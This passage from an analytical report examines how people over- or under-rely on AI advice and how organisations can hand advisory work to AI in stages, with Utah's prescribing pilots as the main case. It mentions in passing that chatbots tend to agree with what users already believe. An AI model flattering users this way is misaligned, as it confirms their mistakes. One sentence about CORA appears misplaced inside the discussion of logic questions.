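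In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to compare a warning with two more elaborate remedies. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some people saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the words the model had generated with the least confidence highlighted in red or pink, or in a version that gave arguments for an answer without stating the answer. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about half the time on the logic questions.

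The table gives the results for logic. The last two columns follow from the rates before them, assuming people would behave the same way regardless of how often the advice was good.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Held firm against bad advice | Right choices if 50% of advice is good | Right choices if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
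| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implied answers both made people significantly better at resisting bad advice. They also seem to have made people less willing to follow good advice, though this effect isn't statistically clear. When half the advice is wrong, the net result looks like a small improvement. With an adviser who is right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting would probably do harm. Experiments that plant many errors therefore tend to overstate the benefit of any remedy that makes people suspicious. In cases where only one of CORA and the doctor was right, CORA was right 78% of the time.

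The reminder appears to have done better than the more elaborate remedies, which would count against the view that general warnings are weak, but the evidence is thin. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. They made 12 comparisons of this ratio with the plain version's across the two tasks, and only the reminder's result on logic was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance. The ratio can also mislead, because it tends to rise when people follow less advice of any kind. In the bank example, it rises from 1.14 to 1.20 while accuracy falls.

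None of the remedies clearly improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. One remedy was to imply the answer by leaving out the last step of the calculation. People given this version completely ignored good advice in 33% of cases, compared with 9% for the plain version, and bad advice in 43%, compared with 15%. Many apparently decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

Each participant saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect it to become less effective with repetition, as people learn to ignore a warning that is usually false. A bank's customers will see the same sentence hundreds of times in a year.

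### Explanations and sources

An explanation might help a client spot a mistake in the reasoning, or it might only make the advice more persuasive. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A program gave its verdict on each review, and for half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. The highlighting raised the switch rate from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05) but hardly changed the hold rate, which went from 72% to 69%.

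Participants who saw no explanation followed 30% of the good advice and 28% of the bad, which suggests that they seldom changed their answers and could barely tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless read the hold rate of 72% as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, participants followed 39% of the good advice and 31% of the bad, and this wider gap is some evidence that the highlighted words helped. But participants' accuracy after seeing the advice was still only 56%. The researchers had picked a set of reviews on which the program was right half the time. It was right on about 86% of reviews in general, so on an ordinary set people would have done far better by copying it.

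Later results are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased agreement with the AI about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a detectable difference. The improvement must have come mainly from people following correct advice more often.

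The kind of explanation can affect this balance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced a higher switch rate than explanations that only showed which features of the case mattered, but a lower hold rate than no explanation. Examples seem mostly to persuade people, although the estimates are very imprecise and the fall in the hold rate could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

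Sources work differently, because a person can use them to check an answer. Blanchard and colleagues report that citations and visible inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar pattern. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, and people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look for evidence.

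A source helps only if the client opens it and can tell whether it supports the claim. Doctors who used CORA usually gave up a correct answer when they thought that at least one of CORA's citations supported a wrong answer. If a bank's app links to the fee table for the fund it recommends, the client can check it in a minute, but a link to a 90-page prospectus mostly makes her think that somebody else has checked it.

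### Displayed confidence

Clients would know when to be careful if an adviser could accurately say how likely each piece of advice is to be right, but advisers' confidence figures have often been inaccurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation.

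One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the questions where humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose an answer did little better than chance. A confidence score can be informative over all questions and still fail on these disagreements, because it can do well overall on easy questions where everyone agrees and nobody needs the score.

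Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, varied how an AI displayed its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a written answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

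None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and did so about as much when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) as when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Perhaps people took the unshaded words as verified. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them opened links less often (32% against 56%) and searched the web less (25% against 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged reliability from the display instead of looking elsewhere, which would mean they relied on the AI's own output to decide when to trust it.

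The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may estimate more accurately when they are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also cite work in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Before a bank shows customers a confidence figure of 90%, it should check whether advice with that label is right nine times out of ten, both overall and in the cases where customers disagree with the app.

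### Knowing where the adviser fails

A description of the adviser's weak spots comes closest to what Lee and See mean by specificity. A manager who reads "this program underestimates glove use in the first two months after a ward opens" knows which forecasts to check, whereas "this program can make mistakes" applies to every forecast. Blanchard and colleagues call such descriptions promising but say that the evidence is limited. In a study they cite, by Cabrera and colleagues, describing an AI's pattern of failures helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas.

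Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated the AI on 15 cases.

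Only this disclosure of a limitation reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions tracked the AI's performance. The set of cases people saw had a much larger effect than the introduction. Participants also struggled to distinguish how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, which is another reason to be wary of questionnaires. They only rated the predictions, so we don't know whether the disclosure would have changed anyone's decision to see a doctor.

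Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, although Ventura and colleagues had expected them to. This is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were right.

The trivia players did learn, since every answer won or lost points, and their errors on questions they answered with AI help fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. They could also stop an AI teammate from answering by itself, and eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving the AIs on. But 73% of these decisions came later than was ideal, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The drop in errors is not clean evidence that practice helps, because the topics changed from round to round and the final rounds were knockouts, so weaker teams may have dropped out of the later figures.

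Practice on an adviser's known errors should combine the two approaches. The manager would make a forecast for a past month, then see what the program would have forecast, and then see how many gloves the hospital used. The examples should include plenty of months on which the program did badly, but also some on which it did well, or the manager will only learn to distrust it. General lessons about AI are a poor substitute, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course.

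### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which answering first reduced over-reliance, even when the AI also gave explanations. The method suits people who know something about the question. A client who has no idea how to split a pension between shares and bonds can only guess, and she learns little by comparing the advice with her guess.

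Answering first also has a drawback, because people become attached to what they have said. In the trivia tournaments, teams failed to adopt right answers from an AI (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they were misled by wrong ones (1.7%). The rate of failure to adopt the right answer was highest, at 64.5%, when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates gave the same wrong answer. The most skilled teams were especially prone to this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* likewise cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

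Chatbots may make this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to agree with what a user already believes. If a client types her own answer into the chat before asking for advice, the chatbot may repeat it. It would be safer for her to write her answer down somewhere the chatbot can't see it.

Discussion can weaken the attachment. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In 5.5% of cases, the teams reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had at first. A client who can only accept or reject a recommendation on a screen cannot reach a new answer this way.

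### Advisers that sometimes decline to advise

An adviser that stays silent when it is likely to be wrong removes some bad advice, but people still have to decide how to treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. One group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group got advice every time. The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

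| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially skilled | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of declining to advise clearly differed between the two groups, although the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to relief, because an adviser that speaks less often spares people who think they know the subject some of the tiring work of weighing recommendations against their own view. In support of this, the skilled group's acceptance fell over time when the AI always advised.

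However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of silence. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised told people to take a particular good option even if they had already chosen another good one. Confident investors may have lost patience with these needless corrections. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether silence reduces over-reliance. The AI that sometimes declined to advise also did so at random. A real one would be useful only if it declined on the right decisions, and a model that guesses when it lacks the answer won't do that.

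It could be worth giving fewer, better-chosen recommendations in a hospital whose senior doctors ignore good ones. A bank whose customers mostly want to know what to do needs to offer them somewhere else to get advice whenever its system doesn't make a recommendation.

### Objections to calibration as a goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. It is, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. She trusted a reliable tool and it was right, but that tells us very little about whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask an experienced hiker.

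In their terms, calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. Many real decisions are "large-world" problems, in which people don't yet know what the options are or even what they want, so there is no right answer to measure calibration against. The standard may also change during the decision, because talking to an AI can change a person's goals. Calibration also reduces the whole decision to whether to accept one recommendation.

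One proposal for improving the theory's mathematics defines good reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome. Benk and Sokol object that this assumes the problem has already been settled, which it hasn't in the hard cases. Their objection seems right, but they also admit that their alternative, judging the process and not the outcome, would mean calling the injured hiker's decision a success if she had reasoned well, which many people would find absurd.

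Lee and See's idea of specificity answers part of the objection. The hiker should have trusted the AI about distance but not about safety, and she could have learned this from a good description of its limits. But she wouldn't have learned from it that distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The experienced hiker might have told her, just as a good financial adviser asks about facts that the client hadn't thought relevant. So calibration is a sensible goal for the glove order and for the parts of a pension plan that concern fees and tax, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept its use for well-defined problems. But it is a poor way to judge the replacement of an adviser whose main work was helping clients decide what they wanted.

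A separate complaint is that researchers measure reliance badly. The switch and hold rates leave out every case in which the person and the adviser agree at the start, including those where both are wrong and the advice makes the person more confident in a mistake. The trivia teams' worst failures began with this kind of false confirmation. Measuring these rates also requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a remedy for over-reliance. The rates may therefore make an app look safer than it will be when customers see its recommendation straight away.

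These are good reasons to keep the two rates and add other measures. Researchers can record how people's confidence changes when both their own answer and the advice are wrong. They can also randomly assign some people to see the advice at once and compare their final accuracy with that of people who answered first. Confidence is worth recording in any case, because on Bo and colleagues' logic questions it rose more after people had chosen wrongly between their own answer and the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

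### Remedies for a new adviser with no track record

When a program takes over from the surgeon, the manager has never seen it succeed or fail. The hospital can partly make up for this before the change by running the program on past months whose real glove use is known, provided that the program's makers didn't use those months to build it. This would show whether its errors have a pattern. If they do, the best first remedy is probably to give the manager a short description of where the program fails, followed by practice on a mixture of months it forecast well and months it forecast badly. Past records won't cover every situation, so the hospital will need to correct the description as new results come in, which is easier if it introduces the program in stages.

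Asking the manager to write down her own figure first also suits a new program. She knows the work well enough for her figure to be informative, and the hospital gets the data it needs to calculate how often she switches to the program's figure and how often she keeps her own. The hospital should also watch for under-reliance, since an experienced manager may be inclined to keep her own figure. Once the program has proved reliable, the extra step may take more time than it is worth.

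The hospital should compare the program's confidence scores with real outcomes before using them or setting any rule about when the program declines to advise. It should also test the program's explanations, because a manager with no experience of the program can't easily tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one. A general warning is honest and does little harm, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

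A bank that installs a chatbot for open-ended money questions has a harder task, because it has no archive of past questions with known right answers. It can still test the chatbot's answers on factual matters, such as fees, tax rules and eligibility, and link each factual claim to a page that customers can check quickly. For other matters, it can tell customers which kinds of question the chatbot handles badly and who will answer them instead.

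## Designing the handover and a way back

When the surgeon stops advising the hospital manager, a program can take over his glove forecasts within a day, but his other work is harder to pass on. He may have known that one ward stocks up on small gloves before holidays, warned her about late deliveries, and answered the phone when an order went wrong. A handover has to reassign each of these jobs, and it should leave the hospital able to bring the surgeon back.

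### What has to be handed over

A bank that moves a client from her adviser to an app first has to decide whether the app will only choose funds or also advise her on whether to invest at all. It also has to pass on her history, and her file may list what she owns without recording how she behaved in the last crash. The bank then has to decide which recommendations the app can make without anyone's approval. Somebody has to be responsible for following up, or nobody will notice if she loses her job six months later. She also needs a way to reach a person who has the authority to change the advice.

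Utah has handed over two medical jobs in this way. The state can relax particular rules for a limited period while a company tests a product. Under one such agreement, Nolla Health's app began prescribing acne treatments in October 2026, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Another company, Doctronic, has renewed existing prescriptions since January for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Both systems go further than an ordinary adviser, because in the later stages they issue prescriptions without waiting for a physician. For the patient, though, the software has replaced the doctor in recommending a treatment, and she still decides whether to use it.

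ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe how the pilots divide the work.

| | Acne pilot (Nolla) | Renewal pilot (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mild to moderate acne in adults | Renewing drugs that a clinician has already prescribed |
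| History | Questionnaire and photographs of the face | Patient's answers and a check of the old prescription |
| Authority | Choosing among preapproved topical treatments | Renewing, with no change of drug or dose |
| Follow-up | Weekly check-ins | A limited number of renewals before a visit to a clinician |
| Route to a person | Messages to a physician at any time | A person on request, and a direct line for pharmacists |

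The weakest part of the renewal pilot is probably the system's access to the patient's medical history. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every renewal involves reassessing the patient, adjusting doses and watching for side effects and new drug interactions. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests. Yet researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in public materials to show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The state lets the system sign renewals, but the check-up that used to come with a doctor's signature now happens only when a patient reaches her limit of renewals.

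The board's members might have pointed this out earlier, but their head said they learned of the pilot from the news, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven of the 14 members signed a letter of protest, and regulators replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's AI office now meets regularly with a working group from the board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot. Outgoing advisers usually know best what the job includes, so an organisation should consult them before it designs the handover, even though this is awkward if it is about to dismiss them.

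Information also has to pass from the system back to the doctor. The JAMA Internal Medicine researchers report that Doctronic's agreement relieves it of the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record. A doctor who takes the patient back may then be unable to find out what the system asked or how the patient answered. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the company share data with a treating provider as needed for the prescription or telehealth care, or with anyone the patient names. A patient who later sees a dermatologist may have to arrange the transfer herself.

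### Testing on past cases

The easiest test is to run the system on cases that are already closed. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99% of cases, Deseret News (2026) reported, but those cases came from urgent care. Treating a new sore throat is different from renewing a heart drug, so this is weak evidence about renewals.

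Agreement rates also treat the human's answer as correct. A mistake shared by the doctor and the program counts as a success, and a problem that only the program catches counts as a failure. The hospital manager's records of actual glove use are a better standard. Where no such record exists, an organisation can at least ask a second expert to judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the program.

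An adviser with a high average score can still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so everyday failure rates may be lower, but testing an adviser only once per case can still overstate its reliability.

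Suppose two programs each choose the right acne treatment 97% of the time. The first always fails on the same 3% of patients, perhaps those with an unusual skin condition. The second fails at random, so any patient might get a wrong answer. The company would have to run the past cases several times to distinguish the two programs. It could send the first program's problem patients to a physician, once it knows how to recognise them. For the second program, it could run every case twice and send a case to a physician when the two answers differ. Changing the wording of patients' answers between runs would also show whether a program is sensitive to phrasing, which matters because real patients won't describe their skin in the words of a medical file.

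### Running unseen beside the human

In the next stage, which engineers call shadow mode, the program produces a recommendation for every new case while the human adviser carries on as before, without seeing it. Nobody acts on the program's output, so its errors harm no one, and the adviser's answer remains independent.

That independence is easy to lose. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A physician who reads the app's prescription before deciding whether she agrees will probably accept some that she wouldn't have written. In the acne pilot's first live stage, as the company describes it, physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already generated, so their agreement rate will reflect both the quality of the prescriptions and the physicians' readiness to go along with them. Nolla could reduce the problem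 without adding a stage by having one of the reviewing physicians choose a treatment from the photographs before she sees the app's choice.

Shadow running can't show how clients will deal with the program. The patient is still talking to a doctor, who asks about facts the patient leaves out, so the program may receive a better history than it will get when it questions patients alone. Language models had this difficulty in the British trial by Bean and colleagues, where they did much worse once members of the public supplied the facts. An organisation also needs to test the program's own questions on real clients, with a human adviser ready to step in.

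### Approving every case

The acne pilot's first stage covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks. According to ABC News, two licensed physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

A simple calculation gives the most that 100 clean cases can prove. If the program makes a serious error in a share $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

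$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share $d$ of errors, the bound rises to about $3/(nd)$, so it doubles when they miss half.

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
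| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Even a first stage with no serious errors therefore can't rule out a serious error rate of one in 34 patients. The true rate for acne creams is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from doctors' decades of experience with these treatments, and 100 patients add little to it. Having two physicians helps somewhat. If each misses half the errors and they miss them independently, together they miss a quarter, and the bound for 100 cases is about 4%. But they look at the same photographs and the same recommendation, so they will tend to miss the same errors.

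The pilot's actual condition is weaker than "no serious error", because a wrong prescription often does no visible harm and so causes no adverse event. The 95% agreement target is also loose, because a program that matches the physicians in 95 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate as low as 89%. A single percentage doesn't distinguish trivial disagreements from dangerous ones, so Doctronic has rated each disagreement for risk. About three months into its pilot, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

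The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the ones already checked. Doctronic's pilot originally moved to its second phase after 250 renewals in total, across a list of about 190 drugs. A group of drugs that made up a tenth of those renewals would have had only 25 cases, which leaves an upper bound of 11% even if all were clean. Utah later changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group, which brings the bound down to 1.2%. A rarely used drug within a group may still have had hardly any renewals. When a company updates its model, the old version's clean cases are likewise only indirect evidence about the new one. An organisation should record which version produced each recommendation and decide in advance how large an update must be to send the program back to an earlier stage.

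### Reviewing afterwards, then sampling

In the second stage the program acts first and a human checks later. This protects the next patient better than the current one, who may already have used the wrong cream for days. Accounts of the acne pilot differ on how often cases are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews, but the company promised, in a post quoted by ABC News, to review every case "at least weekly". It is also unclear whether this stage ends at the 500th patient or covers roughly 500 more after the first 100. The difference matters little statistically, since 600 cases without an error, instead of 500, would lower the upper bound on the error rate only from 0.6% to 0.5%.

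A week's delay is tolerable for a mild skin cream that the patient can stop using, but it would be a poor arrangement for a heart drug or for a recommendation to transfer a pension, where the client may be unable to undo the transfer. Utah's AI office similarly demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to reverse, and no prescribing pilot so far includes controlled substances.

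Doctronic's pilot also shows how slowly evidence can build up. Nonalgorithmic relays figures that the public broadcaster KUER published in October 2026. Of 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. In the renewals they reviewed, physicians found 13 safety concerns in which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them. The company has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a 3% disagreement rate leaves room for these cases. If most of the requests the AI didn't complete went to clinicians, the pilot still depends heavily on the staff whose workload it was meant to reduce.

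In the last stage, physicians check only a sample. The company's post describes an apparently random 10% each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software escalates to a person, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample. Doctronic's plan also ends with random checks of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

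Sampling can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients a month and gives six of them a seriously wrong prescription, a rate that 500 clean cases would barely rule out. A 10% sample has a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. If the reviewer misses half the errors in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 26%, and the chance that nobody has found any after three months is still 40%. Adding every case with a side effect to the sample helps catch errors that patients feel, but not a prescription for a cream that does nothing. For errors of that kind, the weekly check-ins may be more useful than the sample because they show whether patients are getting better.

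A company can improve its chances of catching errors without checking more cases by sampling more heavily where errors are likely or serious, such as among patients who take other drugs, as long as it still checks some cases at random to find problems nobody expected. Utah law may also come to treat these stages differently. Under draft rules of November 2026, neither sampling nor checking afterwards would count as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

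### Errors that no reviewer can see

Breast screening offers a stronger model for testing a handover, because researchers there waited to see what happened to patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support, in which a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the AI took over part of the second reader's work. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported reading cut readings by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading.

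Some of the extra cancers detected with AI support might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. In the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, was just within that margin. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and gave the same share of healthy women a clear result.

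At these rates, a pilot with 100 women would have been nearly useless for this purpose, because it would have had about an 85% chance of containing no interval cancer, with or without AI. MASAI had to be large because interval cancers were rare, and it needed two years of follow-up because no reviewer could have spotted them on the day. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports moving some of the second reader's work to AI but not removing the first reader. The trial tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, and a hospital with different machines or less experienced radiologists might get different results.

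Few organisations can run a trial of this size, but many could include a comparison group, as it did. A bank could introduce its app in a randomly chosen half of its branches first, then compare fees, losses and complaints between the two halves a year later. Without a comparison, it would struggle to tell whether losses came from bad advice or a bad market.

### Conditions for going back

Most staged plans set out what a program must do to advance. In Utah a missed benchmark "stops the advance", and the state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. An organisation also needs conditions for returning to an earlier stage. It should write them down before the launch, because afterwards the people who chose the program will have reasons to explain away each failure.

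The conditions for bringing back human approval have to allow for chance. Suppose a bank brings it back whenever a monthly sample of 100 recommendations shows less than 95% agreement with its experts. A program with a true agreement rate of 97% would fail this test in about 8% of months, and would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in a year. The bank would probably restore human approval when the program was still good, then begin to ignore the rule after a few false alarms. It would do better to check several hundred more cases after a failed test, and to reserve immediate reversal for a serious error or a change in the program itself.

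Somebody must also have the authority to order the reversal, and there must be something to return to. About one in three Americans live where health care is scarce, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If the acne pilot ended, Utah's old licensing rules would apply again at once, but a patient who had no dermatologist before would still have none. Her way back is the physician she can message through the app, who is an employee or contractor of the same company.

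Partial reversals are easier, and Utah has already made some. The state raised the number of renewals that each group of drugs needs before it advances, and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. Neither change required anybody to declare the pilot a failure. A bank could similarly stop its app from handling pension transfers but let it keep recommending savings accounts.

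### Companies that brought people back

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It acknowledged that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and let the affected staff choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

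The dispute was about whether the remaining staff could handle the remaining calls, which the bank could have measured before it announced anything. Running the bot for a few months with the jobs still in place would probably have settled the question. The bank could reverse its decision easily because only weeks had passed. If it had waited a year, many of those 45 people would have been working elsewhere.

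Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

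Klarna restored customers' option of reaching a person but kept its AI assistant, although news reports often say it abandoned AI. Later in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna had originally reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, which shows how a company can miss such a problem. Average satisfaction can stay high because the assistant answers thousands of simple questions well, even if it fails the few customers with a complicated dispute.

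Much of a customer-service agent's work is fixing accounts and payments rather than giving advice. Information about both cases also comes mainly from what the companies chose to make public. The cases are still useful evidence that a handover can fail because of bad staffing estimates or the loss of a human contact, even when the software answers most questions correctly.

### Losing the skill to take the job back

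A hospital that can still call the surgeon doesn't necessarily have a way back, because he may get worse at forecasting once he stops doing it. The best-known evidence comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI system to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

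| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. But the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Critics, including the computer scientist Venet Osmani, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been more tired or hurried.

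The table's last row gives some support to the critics. Trials generally find that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet the rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain why both later rates were low, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much skill, though long enough to change her habits. The study is a good reason to watch for skill loss but doesn't establish how fast it happens.

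The staged handover itself puts physicians' skills at risk. A physician who approves a hundred prescriptions a day gets practice at reviewing prescriptions but not at deciding what to prescribe, and one who checks a 10% sample gets little practice even at reviewing. If the company ever needs these physicians to prescribe for everyone again, they will be out of practice just when their workload jumps. New staff are worse off, because they may never have learned to do the job unaided.

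An organisation can keep the option of returning to human advisers by setting aside some cases for people to handle alone. The surgeon might forecast every fourth month's glove use without seeing the program's figure. The surgeon's forecast will be less accurate whenever the program is the better forecaster, although the manager could see both figures before she places the order. The hospital would also get the same independent comparison as shadow running provides, so it would learn whether either forecaster was getting worse. A large service needs to keep more than one skilled person in practice. A bank that has replaced 500 advisers can't return to human advice with five, and it should either keep a larger reserve or admit that its reversal plan covers only its most urgent clients.

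### Switching without a handover

A patient who downloads Nolla's app has chosen to use it, but the state and the company have arranged the handover. Someone tested the system beforehand, physicians review at least some of its work, and the software passes her to a clinician if the cream doesn't work. If she asks a general chatbot about her acne instead, no one does any of this for her, and she has to manage the handover herself, usually without realising there is one.

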